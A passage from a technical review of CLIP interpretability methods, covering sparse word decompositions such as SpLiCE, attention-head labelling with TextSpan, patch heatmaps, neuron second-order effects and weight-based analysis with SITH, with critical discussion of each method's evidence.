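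They consider linearity the most important condition and tested it by combining pairs of images. They put one image in the top left quarter of a blank canvas and another in the bottom right quarter, then embedded the canvas and both originals. If CLIP is linear, a weighted sum of the two original embeddings should match the canvas embedding. On ImageNet, the best weights averaged 0.48 and 0.45, and the sum had an average cosine similarity of 0.76 with the canvas embedding. Two other image datasets gave similar results, with weights between 0.42 and 0.48 and cosines of 0.75 and 0.76. For pairs of captions joined end to end, the weights were 0.59 and 0.47 and the cosine was 0.88.

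The weights are close to the 0.5 of an average, but the fit for images is only moderate. With a cosine of 0.75, the best sum accounts for about 56% of the squared length of the canvas embedding, and part of that comes from what all CLIP image embeddings share. Bhalla and colleagues found an average cosine of about 0.3 between unrelated photographs before centring. At that level, the best sum of two unrelated images would have a cosine of about 0.37 with a third. The measured 0.75 is well above this, so CLIP does combine the two pictures roughly additively. But the pictures sit in separate parts of the canvas, so the test is only weak evidence about whether "yellow" and "taxi" add up when both describe the same object.

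### Removing "glasses" from faces

Bhalla and colleagues tested editing on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. They set the weights of "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero and checked whether a classifier could still detect glasses. They also measured how accurately it predicted gender, which the edit should not affect. They ran both tests with CLIP's zero-shot classification and with linear probes trained on the word weights.

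| | Glasses | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, original CLIP embedding | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Zero-shot, SpLiCE embedding | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Zero-shot, SpLiCE with glasses removed | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Linear probe | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Linear probe with glasses removed | 0.59 | 0.85 |

The edit was fairly specific. Zero-shot accuracy fell by 19 percentage points for glasses and by one point for gender. Probe accuracy fell by 29 points for glasses and four for gender.

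Bhalla and colleagues do not report how many of the test faces wore glasses, so it is unclear how completely the edit removed the concept. If half wore them, guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50, and the zero-shot accuracy of 0.69 after the edit would mean that half of the original advantage over guessing remained. If 30% wore them, always answering "no glasses" would score 0.70, so the edited embedding might contain no usable information about glasses. Reporting accuracy separately for faces with and without glasses would distinguish between these cases.

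The fall in the probe's accuracy also does not show that the information is gone. The probe had learned to rely on the words that the edit removed, and a new probe trained on the remaining weights might detect glasses through related words. Information about adjectives is especially likely to survive. Bhalla and colleagues found that nouns make up most of SpLiCE's lists, and suggested that a noun can absorb the adjectives that go with it, as "lemon" can stand for both "yellow" and "fruit". In that case, setting the weight on "yellow" to zero would not remove the color, because "lemon" would still represent it.

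Removing a broader concept therefore requires a list of words. To stop backgrounds from misleading a classifier on Waterbirds, Bhalla and colleagues removed "bamboo", "forest", "hiking", "rainforest" and every phrase containing "forest". A linear probe's accuracy on waterbirds photographed on land rose from 0.48 to 0.60, while its accuracy on landbirds on land fell only from 0.98 to 0.97. "Bamboo" is an unlikely word to choose for land backgrounds, but it had the largest weight of any concept among the landbirds in the training set. SpLiCE can thus help find the words to remove, as well as remove them. The same kind of list can reveal biases in a dataset, as Bhalla and colleagues showed with the "woman" and "man" classes of CIFAR100.

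### What the words leave out

SpLiCE's main weakness is that its sums are not very close to the original embeddings. Bhalla and colleagues replaced the 15,000 word vectors with 15,000 random vectors and ran the same procedure. The sums of words often had no higher cosine similarity to the original embeddings than the sums of random vectors did. With so many random vectors, some lie fairly near any embedding, and the Lasso selects them. A high cosine similarity is therefore weak evidence that the words in a sum describe the image.

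The words did far better on zero-shot classification. With 20 to 35 words per image, SpLiCE kept most of CLIP's accuracy on four datasets:

| Dataset | CLIP | SpLiCE |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| SUN397 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| STL10 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| VOC 2007 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

An embedding can change a great deal without losing zero-shot accuracy, because classification depends only on which caption matches it best. The test also favours a dictionary of words, because it compares a sum of text vectors with other text vectors.

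Bhalla and colleagues argue that SpLiCE loses only "non-semantic" information, which would violate their second condition but leave the image's meaning intact. The boundary between semantic and non-semantic information isn't obvious. They give camera orientation and lighting as examples of non-semantic details, but SpLiCE's list for one close-up photograph includes "macro shot", and its list for a black-and-white one includes "blackandwhite bw".

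One could test the argument by examining the part of the embedding that the words leave out, $z - Cw$. If it contains no semantic information, a classifier trained on it should do no better than chance at recognising the objects in the image. Across photographs of a single scene, the omitted part should also change when the lighting changes, but not when an object does.

Existing results suggest that the argument is at best partly right. Many ImageNet classes are species whose names, such as "red-breasted merganser", are not in the dictionary, and adding the class names raised accuracy substantially. Some of the missing information was therefore semantic, but the dictionary had no word for it. Allowing 512 non-zero weights also brought ImageNet accuracy up to that of the original embedding, so some of the loss comes from keeping the lists short.

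Comparing images with images avoids the advantage that text vectors have in zero-shot classification. In *Disentangling Latent Embeddings with Sparse Linear Concept Cones (SLiCC)*, Li, Phan and colleagues (2025) searched for images with the same labels as a query image, using either its original embedding or its SpLiCE version. They used three CLIP models and five datasets, most of which had both broad labels, such as "animal", and finer ones, such as "dog". SpLiCE did worse in all 27 comparisons. With CLIP ViT-L/14 on COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, using SpLiCE lowered the score from 0.794 to 0.747 for broad labels and from 0.694 to 0.659 for finer ones (a perfect ranking would score 1). On the finer labels of PASCAL VOC, the difference was only 0.001. The lower scores suggest that SpLiCE removes some useful information along with any noise.

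### Dictionaries that come from images

A different dictionary might represent images more accurately, but accuracy alone is not enough to choose one, because many dictionaries reconstruct a model's vectors equally well. A sparse autoencoder, for example, learns different but equally accurate dictionaries after small changes to its training. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) describes each dictionary by its cone, the set of vectors it can produce with non-negative weights. Methods for finding concepts differ mainly in how they choose this cone. SpLiCE avoids the ambiguity of learning a dictionary by fixing one in advance, but it must then rely on text vectors to describe images.

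SCoCCA, which Gordon and colleagues published in March 2026, builds its dictionary from the directions that canonical correlation analysis finds in image embeddings. These directions have no names, so SCoCCA matches each one to the average image embedding of a labelled class, choosing the set of matches with the highest total similarity. It then decomposes a new image with the Lasso, but allows negative weights. Gordon and colleagues compared it with SpLiCE on 500 ImageNet classes, using CLIP ViT-L/14 and adding the class names to SpLiCE's dictionary.

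| | SCoCCA | SpLiCE |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between rebuilt and original embedding | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Zero-shot accuracy (original CLIP: 0.75) | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Fall in a class's probability after zeroing its weight | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| Rise in another class's probability after giving it that weight | 0.95 | 0.36 |
| Share of squared weights in the ten largest | 30% | 89% |

The third row shows the largest difference for editing. When Gordon and colleagues set the weight of an image's class to zero, a separately trained classifier almost stopped recognising the class with SCoCCA but usually still recognised it with SpLiCE. A likely reason is that SpLiCE has many overlapping words, so deleting "beagle" may leave "hound" and "dog". SCoCCA has one direction per class, with no near-synonyms.

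SCoCCA classified images most accurately when about half of its 500 weights were non-zero, so its description of an image is far longer than SpLiCE's. In a second comparison, with CLIP ViT-B/32, its reconstructions had a cosine of 1.00. This is weak evidence that its directions correspond to their classes, because that model's embeddings have 512 numbers, and 500 independent directions can reproduce almost any of them, whatever the directions mean. Varimax, which rotates the principal components of the images without using text, also reached 1.00. The ablation results are better evidence. SCoCCA is also less flexible than SpLiCE, because a user can edit only the classes that have labelled images.

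Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Hyperspherical Geometry of CLIP Latent Space*, a paper from July 2026, group images into clusters instead of adding up words. Their method, MovMF-CLIP, first rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in all directions, then gives each one length 1. It describes the resulting points on a sphere as a mixture of 500 clusters, each with a centre $\mu_k$, a concentration $\kappa_k$ and a share $\pi_k$ of the images. The probability that an image $u$ belongs to cluster $k$ is

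$$\gamma_k(u) = \frac{\pi_k\, C_d(\kappa_k)\, e^{\kappa_k \mu_k^\top u}}{\sum_j \pi_j\, C_d(\kappa_j)\, e^{\kappa_j \mu_j^\top u}}$$

where $C_d(\kappa)$ is a constant that makes each cluster's probabilities add up to one. An image gets a high probability for a cluster if it lies close to the centre, especially if the cluster is tight. The method alternates between computing these probabilities and updating the clusters to fit them. Fitting the clusters requires a collection of images, but it does not change CLIP or train a neural network.

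Each cluster is labeled with ten frequent keywords. For a picture of a fruit bowl, SpLiCE listed "fruits", "fruit", "vitamin", "platter", "diet" and "produce". MovMF-CLIP assigned 64.7% to a cluster whose keywords include "apples", 24.4% to one with "bowl" and "oranges", and 9.5% to one with "bananas".

Yu and colleagues measured how well each method's words matched the words in human captions. They found the distance from each word in either set to the closest word in the other, then subtracted the largest distance from 1. MovMF-CLIP scored 0.673 and SpLiCE 0.655. A version of SpLiCE with negative weights scored 0.635, which supports the decision to exclude them. MovMF-CLIP took 9.8 milliseconds per image and SpLiCE 132.7, because MovMF-CLIP needs only one matrix multiplication while SpLiCE solves a new optimisation problem for each image.

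MovMF-CLIP is clearly faster, but its gain in relevance is small and depends on the number of keywords. With three keywords per cluster, it scored 0.644, slightly below SpLiCE. With ten keywords, using 70 clusters instead of 500 barely changed the result, so the measure is not very sensitive to how finely the method divides up images. Unlike SpLiCE's weights, MovMF-CLIP's percentages are probabilities of belonging to a cluster and must add up to 100%, so they do not show how much of each concept an image contains. One picture got 99.66% for a single cluster with the keywords "laptop", "computer", "table", "people" and "man", so changing a weight cannot remove the laptop and keep the table.

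An edit has to use the cluster's centre as a direction instead. In one example, Yu and colleagues took an image's embedding, subtracted its component along the centre of a cat cluster, restored the embedding's original length and passed the result to an image generator. The cat disappeared from the picture. Strengthening that component made the picture more cat-like. They did not measure how often this works or what else changes.

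SLiCC, the method of Li and colleagues, learns its dictionary from labelled images. It gives each label, such as "animal" or "vehicle", a group of between 5 and 20 vectors, and requires an image's weights to be zero for every label that the image lacks:

$$\min_{B,\; A \ge 0} \lVert X - BA \rVert_F^2 \quad \text{with } \alpha_j^i = 0 \text{ if image } i \text{ lacks label } j$$

Here $X$ holds the image embeddings, $B$ is the dictionary, $A$ holds the weights, and $\alpha_j^i$ is the part of $A$ for image $i$ and label $j$. SLiCC alternates between improving the weights and the dictionary. Since each label has several vectors, an image's "animal" part can distinguish a dog from a horse, even though both are labeled only "animal" in the training data.

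This lets users search for images that match one part of a query. With CLIP ViT-L/14 on COCO, searching by the relevant part raised the score for finer labels from 0.694 to 0.785. Doing the same with SpLiCE, by assigning each of its words to the nearest label, lowered it to 0.564. Li and colleagues also tried to avoid manual labelling by using CLIP's zero-shot predictions to assign the labels. That version scored 0.888 on broad labels, compared with 0.794 for the original embeddings, but only 0.693 on finer ones. The label names were therefore enough to separate animals from vehicles but did not help to find the right animal.

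## Contributions of attention heads, image patches and neurons

SpLiCE and related methods describe the finished image embedding without identifying which parts of the model produced it. Gandelsman and colleagues instead wrote the embedding as a sum over layers, divided the attention terms into one piece for each head and image position, and used CLIP's text encoder to describe the pieces.

In layer $l$, head $h$ gives the token at position $i$ a weight $\alpha_i^{l,h}$ and multiplies the token's vector by a learned matrix $W_{VO}^{l,h}$. Adding up the results gives what the attention block writes to the class token:

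$$[\mathrm{MSA}^l(Z^{l-1})]_{cls} = \sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=0}^{N} \alpha_i^{l,h}\, W_{VO}^{l,h}\, z_i^{l-1}$$

Multiplying each term by the projection matrix $P$ gives its vector in the space that images share with text:

$$c_{i,l,h} = P\,\alpha_i^{l,h}\, W_{VO}^{l,h}\, z_i^{l-1}$$

CLIP ViT-L-14 has 24 layers of 16 heads, and it splits a 224-pixel image into 256 patches and adds a class token, so there are 98,688 of these vectors, one for each head at each position. Adding a head's vectors over all positions gives that head's contribution, and adding a position's vectors over all layers and heads gives that position's contribution. The dot product of either sum with a caption's embedding measures how much that head or position adds to the image's match with the caption.

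### Layer normalisation

One step interferes with this sum. Before multiplying by $P$, many versions of CLIP normalise the final class token $x$:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma * \frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + \beta$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the numbers in $x$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The step isn't linear, because $\mu$ and $\sigma$ depend on all the terms together. Gandelsman and colleagues record both values while the model processes the image, then treat them as constants. They make the division part of $P$ and split what remains equally among the attention terms.

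Suppose the class token is (5, 1), the sum of (3, 0) from one head and (2, 1) from another. Its mean is 3 and its standard deviation is 2, so normalising it gives (1, −1), if we ignore the learned vectors. To split this result between the heads, we halve both terms and then subtract 0.75 from every number. This gives (0.75, −0.75) and (0.25, −0.25), which add up to (1, −1).

The split is exact for the image as the model processed it. If an edit changed the second head's output, the real normalisation would compute a new mean and standard deviation, which would also rescale the first head's term. The split misses this effect because it keeps both values fixed. CLIP also normalises the input of every block. This leaves the total for each layer unchanged, but the formulas for single heads and positions must use the normalised vector $\mathrm{LN}^l(z_i^{l-1})$ in place of $z_i^{l-1}$.

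### Direct effects by layer

To find out which terms matter, Gandelsman and colleagues first mean-ablated the direct effects of all the MLPs at once. They did this for three OpenCLIP models trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of captioned images.

| Model | Intact accuracy | MLP direct effects averaged | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 70.22% | 67.04% | 3.18 |
| ViT-L-14 | 75.25% | 74.12% | 1.13 |
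| ViT-H-14 | 77.95% | 76.30% | 1.65 |

They then averaged the attention layers one by one, starting with the earliest. Accuracy hardly changed until the last four, when it fell sharply. Most of what distinguishes one image's embedding from another's therefore enters the class token in those four layers. In ViT-L, that leaves 64 heads to examine.

The MLPs and early layers may still contribute a great deal indirectly, through later layers that use their output, and this test does not alter those indirect effects.

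### TextSpan

A head's contribution varies from image to image, and its role should show in how it varies. PCA would find the main directions of variation but give them no names. TextSpan, the algorithm of Gandelsman and colleagues, looks for directions that come with a name, because it can choose only among the embeddings of candidate descriptions. The aim is a set $\mathcal{T}$ of $m$ descriptions that explains as much of the variance as possible:

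$$V(\mathcal{T}) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert \mathrm{Proj}_{\mathcal{T}}(c_k - c_{\text{avg}}) \rVert^2$$

where $c_1, \dots, c_K$ are the head's contributions for $K$ images, $c_{\text{avg}}$ is their average, and $\mathrm{Proj}_{\mathcal{T}}$ projects a vector onto the span of the chosen descriptions. This problem has no closed-form solution, so TextSpan chooses one description at a time:

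1. Embed all the candidate descriptions and project them onto the span of the head's outputs.
2. Take the dot product of every candidate with every output, and compute each candidate's variance across the images.
3. Choose the candidate with the largest variance.
4. Subtract from every output, and from every candidate, its component along the chosen one.
5. Return to step 2 until there are $m$ descriptions.

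Suppose a head's outputs for four images, after subtracting their average, are (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the candidates are "red" = (1, 0) and "square" = (0.8, 0.6).

| | Dot products with the four outputs | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| "red", round 1 | 2, −2, 0, 0 | 2 |
| "square", round 1 | 1.6, −1.6, 0.6, −0.6 | 1.46 |
| "square", round 2 | 0, 0, 0.6, −0.6 | 0.18 |

TextSpan selects "red" in the first round. Step 4 then reduces the first two outputs to zero and "square" to (0, 0.6), its component perpendicular to "red". TextSpan selects "square" next, but the direction now labeled "square" accounts for only part of the word's meaning.

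The name also depends on the other descriptions in the pool. If we add "furry" = (0.6, 0.8), "red" is still chosen first. By the second round, "furry" has become (0, 0.8), with a variance of 0.32, so it is chosen over "square". What remains of "furry" points the same way as what remains of "square", so the same direction in the head would now be labeled "furry".

Gandelsman and colleagues got their candidate descriptions by asking ChatGPT for short, general descriptions of images. When they noticed a pattern in the results, such as colours or letters, they asked for more examples of it, and ended up with 3,498 descriptions. The extra examples make it easier to describe a colour head in detail, but they also bias the pool towards properties the researchers had already noticed. A head that responds to something they never thought of will get the nearest available description.

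To test how much the descriptions capture, they chose 60 for each of the 64 late heads in ViT-L, replaced each head's contribution with its projection onto those 60, and replaced everything else with its average. Accuracy was 72.77%, compared with 75.25% for the intact model. Averaging the MLPs alone had already lowered accuracy by about a percentage point, so the projection itself reduced it only slightly.

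That result is less impressive than it looks. ViT-L divides the 1,024 numbers it uses per token among 16 heads, so each head handles only 64 numbers before its matrix expands them to full width. Its outputs can vary along only about 64 directions, and 60 descriptions can span most of those whatever they mean. The comparison with other pools is better evidence. At every size from 10 to 60 descriptions per head, the generated descriptions gave higher accuracy than the same number of common English words or random vectors. A pool of 28,767 descriptions written for the ImageNet classes did even better with short lists, but its advantage nearly disappeared at 60.

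### Roles of individual heads

For some heads, the first few descriptions all concern one property. These are examples from ViT-L, where L22.H11 means head 11 of layer 22 (both counted from zero):

| Head | Role | Some of its top descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| L22.H11 | Colour | "A charcoal gray color", "Sepia-toned photograph", "Image with a red color" |
| L23.H10 | Counting | "Image with six subjects", "Image with four people", "The number fifteen" |
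| L21.H11 | Location | "Picture taken in Alberta, Canada", "Picture taken in Cyprus" |
| L22.H8 | Letters | "A photo with the letter V", "A photo with the letter F" |
| L22.H1 | Shape | "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle", "An oval" |

Gandelsman and colleagues checked such labels by finding the images for which a head's contribution best matched its top description, and the images fit the description. They also used a single head's contribution to search for the images most similar to a given one. The colour head returned images with similar colours, and the counting head returned pictures of two objects when given a picture of two objects.

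Several heads can specialise in the same property. Most of the descriptions listed for L21.H0, L21.H9 and L22.H10 are also colours, so removing L22.H11 would leave much of the colour information in place. Other heads have no obvious role. The top descriptions for L21.H6, for example, include Italian pizzerias, a motorsport race, street fashion and an animal trainer. Such a head may respond to nothing coherent, the pool may lack the right description, or the head may have a clear role only in combination with others. TextSpan cannot distinguish between these possibilities because it analyses each head alone and always returns a list.

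### Later tests of head labels

Gandelsman and colleagues assigned the roles by reading the lists. *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (Madasu, Lal and colleagues, 2024) measured how well the descriptions agree and found that larger CLIP models are generally easier to interpret than smaller ones. Gandelsman co-wrote that paper, so it was not an independent check.

In a follow-up, *Pruning the Paradox*, Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025) gave heads a Concept Consistency Score. ChatGPT proposed a label for each late head's top five descriptions, and three other language models judged whether each description fitted the label. The score is the number of descriptions that all three judged to fit. Even in the best of the six models, a ViT-L-14 trained on LAION-2B, only 32.8% of the late heads (21 of 64) scored five out of five. The share was 25% in OpenAI's ViT-L-14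 and 16.7% in its smaller ViT-B-32. Head L21.H6, whose descriptions include pizzerias and motorsport, was labelled "Professions" and scored at most one.

A high score means that a head's five phrases belong together, and the choice of candidates can make that more likely. In OpenAI's ViT-L-14, nine of the 16 heads with the maximum score are labelled "Locations", and the pool contains many sentences of the form "Photo taken in" some place. To test whether the heads matter to the model, Madasu and colleagues set the attention weights to zero in heads that scored five or in heads that scored zero or one, and measured zero-shot accuracy. The table gives four of their results. The numbers of heads in brackets are calculated from the shares they report.

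| Model and dataset | Intact | Without high-scoring heads | Without low-scoring heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-B-16, CIFAR-100 | 68.22% | 51.70% (10) | 65.38% (4) |
| LAION ViT-L-14, CIFAR-100 | 83.37% | 80.07% (21) | 83.25% (3) |
| OpenAI ViT-L-14, CIFAR-10 | 86.94% | 86.29% (16) | 85.97% (11) |
| LAION ViT-B-16, CIFAR-10 | 82.82% | 78.91% (13) | 75.38% (6) |

Madasu and colleagues conclude that removing high-scoring heads consistently does more damage, but the last two rows show the opposite. The first two rows compare groups of very different sizes, and removing ten heads should usually do more damage than removing four. A fairer test compared removing high-scoring heads with removing the same number of randomly chosen heads. Removing the high-scoring heads still did more damage, though the gap was smaller in the larger models.

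None of this shows that a head does what its label indicates. To test this, Madasu and colleagues removed only the location heads from a ViT-B-16 model and measured how well it identified the country where photographs were taken. Accuracy fell from 22.81% to 14.09%, while removing heads with unrelated labels had little effect. This is the best evidence that some labels describe a head's function. The results for object heads were much weaker. Removing them from ViT-B-32 lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for location heads and 0.4 for colour heads.

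*Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca et al., 2025) extended the idea to models that generate text. These have no separate text encoder, so the candidates are the vectors $\mathbf{w}_t$ that the language model uses to score each token in its vocabulary. The algorithm picks the token whose vector has the largest total dot product, in absolute value, with a head's outputs across all samples. It then refits the outputs as a weighted sum of all the vectors chosen so far and repeats the search on the remainder. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) relates this procedure to TextSpan.

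To find heads for a concept, Basile and colleagues use only words for that concept, such as the names of countries, and rank the heads by how much of their variance these words explain. They therefore do not have to interpret a list afterwards. In Mistral-7B, a language model without vision, they reversed the sign of the top-ranked heads' outputs and asked the model trivia questions. With eight heads reversed, 0.8% of the total, it already did noticeably worse on questions whose answer is a country, while its performance on other questions declined more slowly. Reversing random heads from the same layers had no significant effect. Reversing heads chosen by a simpler method, which averages the scores that a head's output gives to country names, harmed performance on both kinds of question equally.

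That last comparison is useful when choosing heads to edit, because a head can favour a concept's words and still have many other functions. Basile and colleagues also report that changing about 1% of heads can suppress or strengthen a chosen concept in vision-language models that classify and caption images. These heads are in the language model, so the results support the general approach but not the labels of particular heads in CLIP.

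### Contributions of image patches

Adding up the terms $c_{i,l,h}$ by position instead of by head shows where in the image the evidence for a caption comes from. Each patch's score for a caption such as "An image of a taxi" is the dot product of the patch's summed contribution with the caption's embedding, and the scores form a heatmap. Gandelsman and colleagues subtract the average heatmap over all ImageNet class captions, which removes whatever a patch adds to every class. The procedure then separates the object from its background by marking the patches above a threshold, and it requires no training on outlined objects.

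The method was tested on 4,276 ImageNet images in which people had outlined the object. The main measure, mIoU (mean intersection over union), is the area shared by the marked and true regions divided by the total area they cover, averaged over object and background. If a taxi covers 60 of 256 patches and the method marks 70, 50 of them on the taxi, the value is 50/80 for the taxi and 176/206 for the background, which average to 74%.

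| Method | Pixels right | mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention weights | 65.67% | 43.83% |
| Best earlier method on each measure | 70.27% | 47.47% |
| Patch contributions | 75.21% | 54.50% |

Attention weights alone locate objects fairly well. Also accounting for what each patch contributes adds nearly 11 points of mIoU.

The heatmap shows scores for positions in the late layers, where a token has already collected information from other patches, so a high score at the taxi's door could partly reflect the street around it. The segmentation results suggest that late tokens still mostly represent their own part of the image. However, the test used the name of the main object in each picture, so we don't know whether colours or materials are equally well localised.

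The split by head and the split by patch can also be combined. For a photograph that includes the Eiffel Tower, the best-matching description for the location head L22.H13 was "Photo taken in Paris, France", and the patches showing the tower contributed most to it. This is more direct evidence for the "location" label than a list of phrases.

### Vision transformers without a text encoder

As described so far, the method needs CLIP, because only a model trained with text has captions in the same space as its image vectors. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2024) applies it to DeiT, DINO, DINOv2, Swin and MaxViT, which learned from images alone or from images with class labels.

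Some of these models combine attention with other operations, such as merging neighbouring patches, so the formula for the sum differs between models. RepDecompose, the first part of the method, derives the formula automatically. It works backwards from the output through the model's calculations, splitting every linear step into terms, and stops when it reaches a nonlinear step.

The second part, CompAlign, translates the terms into CLIP's space. It learns one linear map $f_i$ for each component's contribution $c_i$, so that the mapped contributions add up to CLIP's embedding of the same image:

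$$L = \mathbb{E}\Big[1-\cos\Big(\sum_i f_i(c_i),\, z_{\text{CLIP}}\Big)\Big] + \lambda \sum_i \lVert f_i^\top f_i - I\rVert_F$$

The second term pushes each map towards a pure rotation. Without it, a map could shrink the shape information in a component and enlarge a trace of texture, which would give the component the wrong label. This extension requires training because the maps are learned by gradient descent, although the vision model's weights stay fixed.

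Balasubramanian and colleagues tested the translation on DeiT, a classifier whose final layer has a vector for each ImageNet class. TextSpan can use those vectors to describe a component without translation. On average, 18.5% of the ten classes it found this way were also among the ten it found through CLIP. The overlap fell to 8% with a single map for all components. Choosing ten of the 1,000 classes at random would give an overlap of about 1%, so the translation preserves some information about the components, but most of the labels change.

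Two of their findings limit how far the results for CLIP generalise. When they averaged the direct effects of layers one by one, starting from the last, CLIP and DINOv2 lost all accuracy on ImageNet after a few layers. The accuracy of the four models trained on ImageNet fell gradually and reached zero only after more than half the layers had been averaged, so these models store useful features in many layers. Components also had less distinct roles. Many carried the same property, and single components of Swin and MaxViT responded only weakly to any property, though several together could represent one well.

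Balasubramanian and colleagues score every component for every property instead of giving each component a label. For colour, they embed phrases such as "blue color" and "red color", project the component's mapped contribution and the whole mapped embedding onto the span of the phrase embeddings, and correlate the two projections across images. They also rank components by how closely each one's match to the phrases follows CLIP's own match. This ranking agreed well with the ranking by score, with average correlations between 0.68 and 0.85. Some of that agreement arises because both rankings depend on the same maps and phrases.

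An image search gives more independent evidence because it used the maps only to select components and compared images in the model's original space. For a leopard-print handbag, searching with the components selected for "pattern" returned leopards, and searching with those selected for "fabric" returned bags of similar glossy material. The patch heatmaps also transferred, reaching an mIoU of 52.9% for DeiT, compared with 47.9% for the best earlier method.

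### Second-order effects of neurons

The small direct effect of CLIP's MLPs leaves open what they do through later layers. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, traced one route from each MLP neuron to the output. A neuron computes one number for each token, its activation $p$, and adds that multiple of a fixed vector $w$ to the token. Later attention heads then carry some of it to the class token. For a neuron in layer $l$, the sum over all these heads and all positions is its *second-order effect*:

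$$\phi(I) = \sum_{l'>l}\;\sum_{h,\,i} \big(p_i\,\alpha_i^{l',h}\big)\,\big(P\,W_{VO}^{l',h}\,w\big)$$

The second bracket is the same for every image. If a neuron's activation on a patch is 2 and a later head gives the patch a weight of 0.3, the neuron adds 0.6 times that head's fixed vector to the embedding. The formula leaves out routes through later MLPs and any influence the neuron has on where later heads attend.

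In CLIP ViT-B-32, which has 12 layers, the neurons with the largest second-order effects are in layers 8 to 10, just before the attention layers with the largest direct effects. Each neuron matters for few images, since replacing its effect with an average on all but the 2% of images where it was largest hardly changed accuracy. Gandelsman and colleagues also found that they could replace each neuron's effect with a single direction, multiplied by an amount that depends on the image, with almost no loss of accuracy. Classification apparently depends little on the rest of the effect, even though that direction accounts for only 48.2% of the variance in layer 9.

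The more obvious way to study a neuron is to replace its activation with its average and let the later layers run, which measures its whole *indirect effect*. Doing this to all of layer 9 reduced accuracy to 52.3%, while averaging only the second-order effects reduced it to 29.6%. Gandelsman and colleagues attribute the difference to self-repair, in which later components compensate for what is missing. They prefer the second-order effect because it shows what a neuron normally contributes. The 52.3% figure is the relevant one for predicting the result of an edit, since the later layers of an edited model will also respond.

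Gandelsman and colleagues described each neuron's direction in CLIP's shared space by writing it as a weighted sum of text embeddings, using a pursuit algorithm similar to the one in *Head Pursuit*. They needed 128 descriptions per neuron to come close to the original accuracy. A direction has only 512 numbers, so sums this long, chosen from 30,000 words, could fit almost any direction. Accuracy alone is therefore weak evidence that the words are right.

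They therefore used the words to make predictions. For a pair of classes such as dog and deer, they found the neurons that most affect the choice between them and took the words with the most weight in those neurons' sums. A language model and an image generator then produced pictures of dogs that included the things those words name. If the words are right, these pictures should push CLIP towards "deer". Out of 100 images, an average of 22.7 fooled CLIP, compared with 3.3 when the words were those closest to the difference between the two class embeddings, and 0.3 with random neurons. For ships and trucks, the figures were 5.7, 0 and 0. The words identify things that can mislead the model, although most of the pictures did not fool it.

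Neuron activations can also be used to locate objects. Averaging the activation maps of the 200 neurons whose directions best matched a class name gave an mIoU of 59.0%, slightly above the 58.1% for patch contributions in the same comparison.

The lists of words show why neurons are hard to edit for one concept alone. The top four words for one neuron in layer 9 are "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet", and the images it affects most include cars and boats. Turning that neuron down to remove a yacht from the embedding would also weaken the evidence for a cabriolet.

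## Concepts named in the weights of attention heads

TextSpan names a head based on the head's outputs for a particular collection of images, so a head that responds to letters would get some other name if the collection contained no lettering. TextSpan also describes each head as a whole. The label "colour" doesn't identify the part of the head that carries red, so someone who wants to weaken red has to remove green and blue too.

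In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid both problems by analysing a head's weights, which are the same for every image. Their method, SITH (Semantic Inspection of Transformer Heads), splits each head into up to 64 directions and describes each in a few words. They applied it mainly to the last four layers of the ViT-L-14 model that Gandelsman and colleagues had studied, which gives 4,096 directions in 64 heads.

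### Splitting a head into pairs of directions

A head multiplies each token by its *value-output matrix* $W_{VO}$, the product of a value matrix and an output matrix. In ViT-L-14, this matrix has 1,024 rows and columns but a rank of at most 64, because each head handles only 64 numbers per token.

*Singular value decomposition* (SVD) writes such a matrix as a sum of simple parts:

$$W_{VO} = U\Sigma V^\top = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

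The left singular vectors $u_i$ have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and so are the right singular vectors $v_i$. The singular values $\sigma_i$ are never negative, and the largest comes first. If we write a token as a row of numbers $x$, the matrix turns it into

$$x\,W_{VO} = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \sigma_i\, (x \cdot u_i)\, v_i^\top$$

The head multiplies the token's component along $u_i$ by $\sigma_i$ and writes that amount of $v_i$. Suppose a token's component along $u_1$ is 2, $\sigma_1$ is 3, and the token's attention weight is 0.5. The head then adds $(0.5 × 3 × 2)v_1 = 3v_1$ to the class token.

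A large singular value doesn't guarantee a large contribution. A pair with $\sigma = 3$ and a token component of 0.1 writes less than one with $\sigma = 1$ and a component of 2. TextSpan measures what a head contributes on real images, while SITH describes what it could contribute if it received suitable tokens and attended to them. SITH can therefore show that a head can write "beach", but not which images make it do so. Gentile and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave the query and key matrices, which produce the attention weights, to future work.

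The MLPs are also left out. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* applies the same decomposition to MLP weights, where each part pairs a detector of input patterns with the output it controls.

To name a right singular vector, Gentile and colleagues first map it into the space that images share with text. They apply CLIP's final normalisation and projection to the vector, scale it to length 1, subtract the average image embedding and rescale the result. They also subtract the average word embedding from each word embedding, as SpLiCE does.

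The SITH paper calls its method "data-free", which is slightly too strong, because the average image embedding comes from CC12M, a large dataset of captioned images. Subtracting an average is also harder to justify here than in SpLiCE. It makes sense for a whole image embedding, which contains the part that all images share, but a singular vector is only one direction in which a head can write and need not contain that part.

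### How COMP chooses words

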